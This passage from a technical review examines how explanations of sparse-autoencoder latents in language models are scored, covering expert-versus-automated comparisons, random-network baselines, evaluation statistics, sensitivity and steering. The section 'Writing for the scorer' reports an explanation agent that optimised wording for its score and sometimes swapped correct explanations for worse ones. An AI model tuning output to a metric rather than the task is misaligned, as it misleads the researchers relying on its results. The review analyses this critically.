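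The experts used Neuronpedia, where they could test their own prompts and amplify latents. Each explanation had to account for most of the latent's activations, take one or two short sentences, hold for edge cases and weak activations, have clear boundaries, and state any clear effect on the model's output.

| Score | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
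| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Latents with the top score | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The summary at the top of the post makes the gap look larger than it is, because it compares the experts' detection score (58 percent) with the other two methods' averages (82 and 84 percent). The experts' average was 67.6 percent.

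Nearly all of the 16.2-point gap between the experts and Delphi comes from detection and fuzzing, and only about half a point comes from embedding. Embedding scoring doesn't require a model to apply the explanation as a rule, so the experts seem to have identified the right subjects and lost points when Claude used their explanations to make yes-or-no decisions. But embedding scores can't show whether the experts' extra detail was correct, because precision raises them only slightly.

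Chance is unlikely to explain the experts' low scores, even with only 27 latents. If each of the three methods had a one-in-three chance of winning on any latent, the experts would win one latent or none in about one study in 4,000. The 2.2-point gap between the agent and Delphi, which won 13 latents each, could easily be chance. A bigger weakness than the sample size is that the study covers one layer of one model with one scorer. In their post, Parkhamchuk and Payne don't report how many experts took part or how they chose the latents.

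### Nineteen failures in fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne built the agent because they had found many faults in Delphi's explanations. They compared Delphi's explanations of the first 50 latents in the SAE with human-written ones, and judged that 19 of Delphi's failed at least one of the five criteria.

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Long lists of tokens for a latent, with no mention of a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
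| Missed the effect on the output | 7 | A description of the preceding text, for a latent that anticipates words about applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, where 14 words about times in formal event announcements were enough |

They call the first kind "sensitivity" failures, but the fault is in the scope of the explanation, not in how reliably the latent responds.

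With only 50 latents, the failure rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 52 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne also set the criteria and judged the explanations themselves, and they mention no blind review or second rater in the post. Some of the failures would matter only to some readers. For example, the 89-word explanation was correct, and someone who only wants to know what activates a latent may not care about its effect on the output. Nine of the 50 explanations, or 18 percent, were too broad, too narrow or wrong about the activating text.

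### "So far" and "applications"

One latent fires on the phrase "so far". Delphi's explanation was just that phrase, and it scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert's more detailed explanation, that the latent activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", scored 59 percent.

The detection and fuzzing scores that Parkhamchuk and Payne give for single latents are all multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with a test of 200 passages. Suppose 100 of them activate the latent. To score 97.5 percent, Claude must have judged 195 passages correctly, so at least 95 of the activating passages must have matched "so far", and these match the expert's longer explanation too. The phrases the expert added could cause a false alarm only in a passage that contains "thus far" or "to date" but doesn't activate the latent, and both phrases are rare in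 random text. If Claude had applied the longer explanation correctly, it should have scored about as well as with the short one, or slightly better.

Instead, the scorer got 82 passages wrong. It may have treated the explanation as requiring several phrases at once, and so rejected most of the activating passages. Or it may have picked out the single words "so" and "to" and accepted ordinary passages that contained them. Either mistake could produce a score of 59 percent, and so could a technical fault in how the experts' explanations reached the scorer. The scorer's answers to individual passages would show which of these happened.

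Rewording alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop, since Van der Ben and colleagues found that detection scores barely changed when a language model paraphrased an explanation. Unlike a paraphrase, the expert's text adds conditions, and the scorer has to handle each one correctly.

The other latent predicts that the next token will relate to applications. The expert described it this way, and that explanation scored 55 percent on detection, close to guessing. Delphi's explanation, which describes the preceding text, scored 85.5 percent.

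To use the expert's explanation, the scorer has to work out what Gemma would predict at each point in a passage. In "the new alloy has many industrial uses", for example, the latent could fire on "industrial" because Gemma expects "applications" next, even though that word never appears. A description of the kind of phrase that comes before "applications" is much easier to check.

EleutherAI saw the same problem in 2024, when it ran its pipeline on the latents from Marks and colleagues' classifier of professors and nurses. One latent fired on a mixture of function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common, but it promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar tokens. Anyone trying to remove gender from the classifier would understand from those tokens why the latent mattered. But a scorer given the explanation "this feature promotes gendered pronouns" has to predict when the model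 was about to use one.

Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the latents they looked at are output-centric, and they consider all the automated explanations of these latents wrong. That judgment seems too strong for the "applications" latent. Its explanation scores 85.5 percent, so it must describe the activating text fairly well, but it leaves out how the latent affects the model's output.

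### Why accurate detail can cost points

A more complete explanation raises the score only if the scorer can apply it. Suppose a short explanation fits 90 percent of the activating passages and none of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.95. A complete explanation fits every activating passage but is harder to use. It will score lower than the short one if the scorer misjudges more than 5 percent of the passages when using it.

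A stronger scorer would probably make fewer of these mistakes. EleutherAI found that detection and fuzzing scores depended on the scorer's size even when the explanations stayed the same, although scores from different models were correlated. Parkhamchuk and Payne used only Claude Haiku 4.5. Atkinson and Feucht reported that even the large scorers of 2023 were worse than people at predicting activations from an explanation.

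Experts also tend to look at weak activations, which Parkhamchuk and Payne say make up more than 98 percent of all activations and are much noisier than the strongest ones. For example, one latent in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) fires on a word that came just before "board" earlier in the text, as when "black" appears again after "blackboard". Almost all of its stronger activations fit this description, but some of the weakest don't.

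Someone explaining this latent has to decide whether to mention its weak activations. If they are noise, mentioning them lengthens the explanation without helping anyone predict them, but if they follow a second pattern, leaving them out makes the explanation too narrow. Researchers can't always tell which is the case. Kissane and colleagues, who judged 30 latents per layer themselves, warn that human judgement may be flawed.

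However, weak activations alone don't explain why the experts scored so badly. Delphi's tests normally include passages from every activation decile, so an explanation that correctly covers weak activations should gain points on them. The experts would lose points only if the qualifications in their explanations were wrong or the scorer misapplied them.

A third latent's low scores are harder to explain. An expert described it as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and Parkhamchuk and Payne say the explanation was accurate in manual testing. It scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing. Random guessing on 200 passages would almost always score between 43 and 57 percent, so Claude must have been choosing the wrong passages systematically. The phrase "nonstandard ways" may have led it to look for odd grammar in passages that an expert would call nonstandard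 for some other reason. The explanation could also be less accurate than the manual tests suggested. People who test an explanation by hand usually make up sentences that fit their idea of the latent, and a latent can respond to them but still fire mostly on something else in ordinary text.

### Writing for the scorer

The agent could see its scores, and this changed what it wrote. On the latent for grammatical words, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times for a 2 percent improvement without investigating any further. If the 45 wordings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best would still be expected to score about 2.2 points above the average.

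The agent could also turn a latent up and read what the model wrote, which is how a researcher would identify an output-centric latent. It rarely did this, because the results didn't improve its detection or fuzzing scores. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its explanations became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one did better than both Delphi and the agent.

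Choosing the highest-scoring explanation is sometimes reasonable. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had a language model write 25 candidate descriptions for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one with the best simulation score. In one example, a candidate about technical terms scored 0.04, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. These candidates made different claims about the neuron, and the one that fitted its activations scored higher. When candidates differ only in wording, differences in score mostly reflect chance and the scorer's tendencies.

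Choi and colleagues also compared a person's descriptions with automated ones. Four people described some neurons, and the one who scored consistently higher, an author of the paper, then described 100 neurons. This person could see the scores and revise, and made about three attempts per neuron. On new passages, the person's best descriptions averaged 0.55 and the automated ones 0.61. The automated method had 25 attempts per neuron, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

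Some of this may also come from the scorer, which Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned on machine-written descriptions. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the averages were 0.34 and 0.38, and the automated description scored higher on 65 neurons instead of 75. They warn that a fine-tuned scorer can learn patterns that people wouldn't recognize and give high scores to descriptions that people find less interpretable. They suggest training scorers on the activations that a person would predict from a description.

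People also write for the scorer outside research projects. Visitors to Neuronpedia have submitted their own explanations to compete with GPT's. One tried several phrasings, apologizing for "spamming answers", because GPT's explanation had the best score despite missing something important. Another preferred someone else's explanation of a neuron to their own, which had the top score. These are only comments, and there is no evidence of how common the experience is.

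Writing for a score may explain why people have done so much worse in some comparisons than in others.

| Comparison | Who wrote the human explanations | Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Contractors | Simulation | Higher | Lower (GPT-4) |
| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | People explaining 100 features | Detection | 0.74 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | An author who could see the scores | Simulation | 0.55 | 0.61 |
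| Parkhamchuk and Payne, 2026 | Experts writing to five criteria | Detection | 0.58 | 0.81 and 0.85 |

Detection scores for explanations written by people fell from 0.74 to 0.58 between the two studies in the table, although the second group were experts with more tools. Explainer models have improved since 2023, but that would raise the models' scores without lowering people's. The two studies used different models, latents and scorers, which may account for some of the fall. The instructions are another likely cause, since the experts in 2026 had to cover edge cases and effects on the output, which a detection test doesn't reward much.

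### A limit in the latents or in the scorer

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the experts' failure to beat the automated methods is weak evidence that SAE quality limits how high explanations can score. A latent may be polysemantic, or it may cover only part of a concept because the SAE has split the concept among several latents. It may also fail to fire in some cases where it should because a more specific latent fires instead, which researchers call absorption. Neither a person nor an automated method could describe such a latent well in a single sentence.

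To support this, they sorted the 27 latents by how much of each one's activation comes from its most common token.

| Share from the most common token | Latents | Experts | Agent | Delphi | Best score for each latent, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| 20 to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 10 to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.0% |
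| Under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% | 76.7% |

The best scores fall as a latent's activations spread over more tokens, which is consistent with a ceiling on scores. Latents that respond to many different tokens may really be messier, or they may be regular but depend on context, which makes them harder to describe and harder for a scorer to check.

The ceiling doesn't explain the experts' results so well. The experts trailed Delphi by 19.5 points on latents that fire mainly on one token, the widest gap in the table, and by 16.7 points on the most diffuse latents. If messy latents were holding the experts back, the gap should have been smallest on the single-token latents. Parkhamchuk and Payne write that the gap between methods grows as latents become more diffuse, but these averages don't show that. With only five latents in most groups, the differences between the gaps could be chance.

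A low score from the experts is also a poor indication of how high a score could go. The script that picked the highest-scoring style beat both automated methods, so neither method can have reached the highest possible score on every latent. Parkhamchuk and Payne also compare two equally broad explanations. "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95 percent on detection for one latent, and "function words in narrative text" scored 39 percent for another. Nearly every English passage contains function words, so the second explanation would be a poor guide to any latent, even one with a clear pattern. The gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence for their view that some latents have lower maximum scores.

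Other agents have improved on earlier methods. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports 7.7 percent better prediction accuracy than existing methods on hard-to-interpret SAE latents, using agents that run experiments and revise their explanations. The agent in *From Input to Output* scored 13.1 points higher than *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent for explaining latents, on the paper's test of activating text. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to separate a neuron's meanings before revising the explanation, which could help when one sentence isn't enough. All these systems learn from the model's activations as they work, so some of their gains may come from fitting explanations to the test. Still, their results make it less likely that a single attempt produces the best possible explanation of a latent.

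Limits in the latents could well explain why even the best explanations score lower on some latents. But they don't explain why an expert's correct and more complete explanation of "so far" lost 38 points. The evidence suggests that this loss came from the scorer.

A further test could show whether the experts' explanations score badly because of the latents themselves or because Claude misapplies the explanations. People and a stronger language model would each read the experts' and Delphi's explanations for the same latents, without knowing who wrote them, and make the same yes-or-no decisions as Claude. If the latents are the cause, the experts' explanations would score badly whoever applied them. If Claude misapplied them, they would score as well as Delphi's or better when others applied them. Adding the details to a short explanation one at a time would also show which ones lower its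 score.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable set of test passages. Up to 50 passages activate the latent, at levels from weak to strong. Another 50 are random passages that don't activate it, and up to 50 more are harder inactive passages that activate a latent with a similar direction. In the paper, two language models write explanations and each scores the other's, so neither scores its own. The test would also need enough examples of rarer patterns. If 5 percent of the activating passages contain "thus far" or "to date", mentioning those phrases adds at most 2.5 points of balanced accuracy.

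One person judging 150 passages against two explanations for each of 27 latents would have to make 8,100 decisions. At ten seconds each, that is about 23 hours of work, which is feasible for a single study. The study still wouldn't evaluate output-centric latents fairly, because their explanations need to be tested against what the model writes.

### Patterns that people miss

The experts in this study knew about interpretability, but they may not have known much about the subjects that the latents respond to. A person can only recognize a pattern in chemistry or law if they know enough about the subject, so their rating of a latent may reflect how much they know.

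A LessWrong post, *Not all features are created equal*, describes a feature of Gemma 3 27B whose pattern the models missed. The feature fires on text about big O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. One automated method explained it as "O" and another as exclamations of surprise, and both explanations scored close to chance. A programmer would recognize the notation at once, but to someone who had never seen it, the passages might look like unrelated text with a stray letter. The post also describes a feature that its author considers nonsensical, which fires on African history, database manuals, Python code and guides to Venice. A low score can't distinguish that feature from the one for big O notation.

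Language models and people also miss different patterns. A person can see that a list of tokens all end in "u", but Parkhamchuk and Payne note that language models struggle with patterns of letters when they have only a few examples. A language model is trained on text about far more subjects than any one rater has read about. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that its agents found insightful explanations for latents that its authors couldn't make sense of until a model suggested the pattern, including one that fires on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism.

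Bills and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023 that some neurons stand for single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. A person would rate such a neuron as meaningless, and neither a person nor a model could easily write a short explanation of it. Nobody knows how common these neurons are, because someone reading the passages that activate one can't tell a concept without a name from no concept at all.

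Little direct evidence shows how much subject knowledge changes people's ratings. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends recruiting experts to judge descriptions of specialized concepts, but it used crowd workers as raters. The closest evidence comes from Hoyle and colleagues' study of topic models, which measured how unfamiliar words affected people's scores. A similar check for SAE latents would have specialists and non-specialists judge the same passages from a technical field, and use intruder detection to test whether the specialists had found a real pattern.

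## High scores without understanding

Explanations of SAE latents can score well even when the language model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when SAEs were trained on the activations of a model with random weights and another model explained the latents, the explanations often scored about as well as those for a trained model. A high score can also come from the choice of examples, or from a statistic that barely changes when certain mistakes are made. Adding human raters doesn't always help, because people who read the same examples as the scorer often make the same mistakes.

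### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each.

| Version | What they did to the model |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left it unchanged |
| Random, with random embeddings | Replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the trained weights |
| Random, with trained embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained numbers that represent tokens at the model's input and output |
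| Starting point | Used the weights the model had before training began |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared |

In the control, the word "tasks" enters the network as a different list of numbers each time, so no latent can depend on which word it was. An explanation should therefore do no better than guessing.

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. Detection gave similar results. With 100 latents per SAE, the comparison could have missed a small gap. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.02.

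The gap was wider in the smaller models. Bricken and colleagues also found that explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In chess, another team found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a word such as "serendipitous" is already rare and meaningful before any network processes it.

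Their examples support this. One latent from a random network fires on "tasks", in passages about cryptocurrency and about mitochondria. Another fires on the token "lat", which appears inside "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A random network still treats the same token in the same way each time, so the token leaves a recognizable trace. Suppose the network's input is a mixture of a few active items, $x = Dz$, where $z$ says which items are active and $D$ holds a direction for each. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

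$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the list of active items is the same, and an SAE can recover it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but small simulations suggested that random layers preserve this structure and may even sharpen it. Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

Human raters would probably not have caught the problem. Anyone who saw "tasks" highlighted in every passage would call the latent clear, and they would be right about what activates it. Raters using a rubric that also covers a latent's effect on the output, like the one Anthropic's annotator used in 2023, would probably have scored it somewhat lower, because a network with random output weights promotes random tokens. Nobody has tested this, since the study included no human ratings.

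#### A sign of learning that the scores miss

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models. In random models it was usually lower and didn't rise with depth.

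In random models, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanation scores. The trained model also had some latents that responded to many tokens and still scored well, so their explanations must describe something that different words have in common. An average score doesn't distinguish these latents from the many that respond to a single token. Entropy can't identify them by itself, because a latent that fires on 20 unrelated tokens also has high entropy. The control latents, for example, had high entropy but poor scores.

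In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely run the same evaluation on a random network. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and Klotz and colleagues instead used SAEs with random weights, which show what a score looks like when the SAE has learned nothing. An SAE trained on a random network does learn patterns, but they come from the text. Explanation scores can exceed the random-weight baseline without exceeding the random-network one.

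### Patterns that come from the choice of examples

An earlier study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), also compared parts of a network with random ones. It studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, by looking at the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly in four collections of text totaling 624,712 sentences.

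The sentences that activated Neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three text collections. Among Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one collection would have had a clear and confident explanation that failed on the other two.

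Two people then read sets of ten sentences and noted whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction in the network's activations, and some contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know whether a set's sentences were random or strongly activating.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
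|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

People found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons. The human ratings failed here, and agreement between raters made the result look more reliable than it was. The patterns were real, since people rarely found one in random sentences. But because random directions had them too, a pattern in a neuron's strongest examples couldn't show that the neuron was special.

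Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each of the four collections also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. The furthest sentences in one collection therefore have little in common with the furthest in another. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections.

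Some meanings may carry over from one text collection to another. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 23 to 30 percent of the word-neuron pairs checked. This held in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4 percent of pairs.

The annotators could have caught the illusion by comparing the same neuron across text collections, as the researchers recommend. Newer methods reduce the risk by drawing on large mixed collections and sampling both weak and strong activations, but they don't remove it. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the source of the texts, none of the four explanation scores they tested stayed consistent.

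### Statistics that ignore wrong labels

Even with a fair sample of text, the statistic can give a bad explanation a high score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng put 18 statistics, including the ones earlier studies had used, into the same mathematical form and ran two sanity checks on them. Both checks start with labels marking which inputs contain the concept in the explanation. In the missing labels test, they delete half of these labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add wrong labels, as if it were too broad. A reliable score should drop in both tests.

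Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on 100 of 10,000 texts and 0 on the rest, and a perfect explanation fits exactly those 100. The table shows what happens if the explanation instead fits only 50 of those texts, or fits all 100 plus 100 others.

| Statistic | Perfect explanation | Half the labels missing | 100 wrong labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| $F_1$ | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
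| Intersection over union | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Average activation with the concept, minus the average without it | 10 | 9.95 | 5 |

The last two statistics each miss one kind of error almost completely. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 statistics, and only five passed both checks: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, $F_1$, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, which is all that a rater measures when shown only strongly activating inputs, did not pass both.

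Correlation also failed when the researchers computed it on a mix of strongly activating and random texts, as in one version of simulation scoring, because such a sample rarely includes texts that the explanation labels wrongly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation's precision can be as low as 0.50, but random texts so rarely contain "2001" that its score will nearly always be perfect.

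Replacing the language model with people wouldn't fix any of this, because the score is calculated the same way whether the labels come from a crowd worker, a researcher or a program. People could expose a wrong explanation only if the test showed them inputs on which it leads to wrong predictions.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng acknowledge. For example, a measure that passes could still give high scores to explanations of latents in a random network. The explanation "the word 'tasks'" would have a correlation near 1 with a latent that fires on that word, whether or not the network had learned anything.

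### Features that stay silent when they should fire

An explanation can describe everything that activates a latent even if the latent has low sensitivity. For example, a latent might fire only on harmful requests but miss most of them. Anyone who relied on the latent to find harmful requests would be misled, and the activating passages would not reveal the problem.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without a written explanation. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked it to write new ones that share what the originals have in common. They then ran ten of the new passages through the model being studied and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share that activated it. In early trials, adding a written explanation to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently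 because some explanations were too general.

The researchers tested latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 fired often enough to test and still fired when the researchers shortened the passages to about 21 tokens. Most of these had high sensitivity, but some with excellent explanation scores did not.

| Latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9 | Number | Share |
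|---|---|---|
| All | 1,347 | 100% |
| Sensitivity of 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| Sensitivity of 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity of 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the zeros. If a latent fired on half of such passages, the probability that ten independent passages would all fail to activate it would be about 1 in 1,000. But the ten passages came from a single request to the language model, so they could share a flaw. For three of the eight latents, the new passages began with the words that should have activated the latent. Tian and colleagues say this may have caused the failure, since passages with little text before the key word failed more often in general.

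Overall, explanation scores and sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, while SAEBench's explanation scores generally rose with dictionary size. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a specific latent, such as one for algebra, fires in place of a general one, such as one for mathematics. Larger dictionaries have more specific latents. The sensitivity figures may understate the problem, because the filters removed an average of 79 percent of the latents from the largest SAEs and probably favoured simple ones.

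#### What people made of the silent texts

The researchers also checked whether the new passages resembled the old ones. Team members rated 102 passages without knowing where each came from. They compared each one with several passages that activated the latent, using a four-point scale from "indistinguishable" to "unrelated". All the latents had explanation scores of at least 0.9.

| Source of the passage | Number | Rated "indistinguishable" |
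|---|---|---|
| New passages that failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% |
| Real passages that activate it | 24 | 83% |
| New passages written for a different latent | 16 | 0% |

People who read only the activating passages would not have noticed the problem. They would have expected the latent to fire on about 49 of the 62 passages where it did not.

Alternatively, the latent might respond reliably to something narrower than the raters or GPT-4.1-mini noticed, such as a particular kind of context before the key word. In that case, its sensitivity to the true pattern would be high, and the passages would be poor tests of that sensitivity. Either way, someone using the latent can't predict when it fires from the pattern that people see.

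#### Low scores on readable latents

Some latents had the opposite combination, with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and an explanation score of 0.6 or less. Tian and colleagues looked at examples and found that these latents generally seemed interpretable. They attribute the mismatch to noise in the explanation scores.

These low scores are odd, because a scorer that rejected all 14 passages in the SAEBench test would normally score 0.71. To score 0.6 or less, a scorer must get at least six wrong. Only four passages are chosen because they activate the latent, so the scorer must usually have accepted at least two random passages, perhaps because the explanation was too broad. A human reader would have caught these errors by looking at the activating passages. The researchers inspected the examples themselves, but the latents' high sensitivity is independent evidence of a pattern, since GPT-4.1-mini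 reproduced it.

### Explanations that don't identify causes

None of these tests shows what a feature does inside the network. To find out, Huang and colleagues gave neurons in GPT-2 XL the activations they had on a different prompt and watched whether the answer changed to match. They did this for groups of neurons as well as single ones. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer matched the second prompt:

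$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs with the answer to the second prompt}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They ran this test on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting units or naming a capital city. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced the activations of the highest-ranked ones. The first ranking used the scores of GPT-4's explanations that mentioned the concept, the second used how selectively each neuron fired on words for the concept, and the third was random.

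On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random ones. Explanations about numbers did better than random selection but far worse than ranking neurons by how selectively they fired. The explanations would therefore have been almost no help to a researcher trying to edit facts about capital cities in the model.

The ranking by selective firing uses only activations, so its success shows that watching when neurons fire can help to find the ones that matter. The explanations and their scores did not capture that information. Even so, it took many neurons to change the answer. In the first layer, the most selective 20 percent, more than 1,000 neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

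They also compared GPT-4's scores with their own measure of how well each explanation predicted its neuron's firing. For 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, the correlation was −0.1. The narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, weakens this evidence because it left little variation to correlate with the other measure.

Human raters would not have caught the causal problem by reading activating passages. If a neuron fires on years, raters will correctly say so, but neither they nor a scorer can tell from the passages whether later layers use the neuron. Testing that requires changing the neuron and observing the effect on the output.

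#### Disputes about causal tests

Causal tests can mislead as well. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that methods which search for a direction that controls a behaviour can create interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that under Makelov and colleagues' definition even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their methods. Some of Wu's group helped to develop the methods, so they have a stake in the argument. The dispute matters less for the neuron test, which takes a ranked list of neurons and doesn't search for a direction that gives the desired answer.

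#### Describing the output instead

An explanation meant to help change what a model writes should probably describe the latent's effect on the output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue. They found that these output-centric descriptions were often more abstract versions of the ones based on activating texts. Seeing the tokens that a latent promotes would also help a human rater, who could then notice when they don't match the texts that activate it.

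A latent's effect can also have a score of its own. Arad and colleagues introduced one in 2025 that starts with the tokens a latent seems to promote, called $M$. They turn the latent up and measure how much support those tokens gain:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}}(M) - P_{\text{before}}(M), \qquad P(M) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $r$ is the best rank of any token in $M$, $p$ is the highest probability of any token in $M$, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If the best token is near the top of the list both times and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.30, the score is about 0.29. A latent can score near zero on this test even if its activating texts follow a perfect pattern.

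### Interpretability scores and steering

Researchers often hope to use interpretable latents for steering, or turning a latent up to change what a model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better explanation scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five kinds of SAE and six levels of sparsity. They computed the explanation scores with the SAEBench test on 1,000 latents from each SAE.

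To steer a model, they add the latent's direction $v_f$ to the model's internal state $x$:

$$x_{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

The number $m_f$ sets the scale, for example as the latent's highest activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A language model then rates the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept ($C$), follows the user's instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

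$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a 0 on any of them makes the score 0. For each SAE, the researchers tested 100 latents with ten instructions. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to compute the final score.

Average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, and they were weakly related to the explanation scores. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if both scores rank every pair of SAEs in the same order, was 0.30, with a 95 percent range of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this would mean that the SAE with the higher explanation score steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

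The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. It was 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents per token, and slightly negative but not clearly different from zero for those with 520 or more. The SAEs that Tian and colleagues took from Google's Gemma Scope have 20 to 200 active latents, so the overall figure may understate the relation for SAEs that people use in practice.

#### After choosing the latents that steer well

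Many latents have little effect on the output, so the researchers looked for a quick way to find those that do. They turn up one latent and measure the change in the probability of the model's most likely next token:

$$\Delta C_1 = -\ln p_{\text{after}} + \ln p_{\text{before}}$$

If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the result is −1.10. A large change in either direction suggests that the latent matters to the output. They sorted latents by the size of this change, tested groups of them and kept the best group for each SAE.

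| Latents used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by the output score of Arad and colleagues | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by the change in probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52 percent improvement over the output score, which is the average difference between two percentage gains over no selection. Calculated directly from the scores, the improvement is about 41, 37 and 13 percent on the three models, or 30 percent on average.

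After this selection, Kendall's coefficient fell to 0.08, with a range of −0.06 to 0.22. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability doesn't predict steering among the most effective latents. Their evidence is indirect, because they apparently compared the steering scores of the selected latents with the same explanation scores as before, which describe each SAE as a whole. The selected latents might be more or less interpretable than the rest. The study also didn't compare individual latents, so it can't show whether latents with clear explanations steer better than others in the same SAE.

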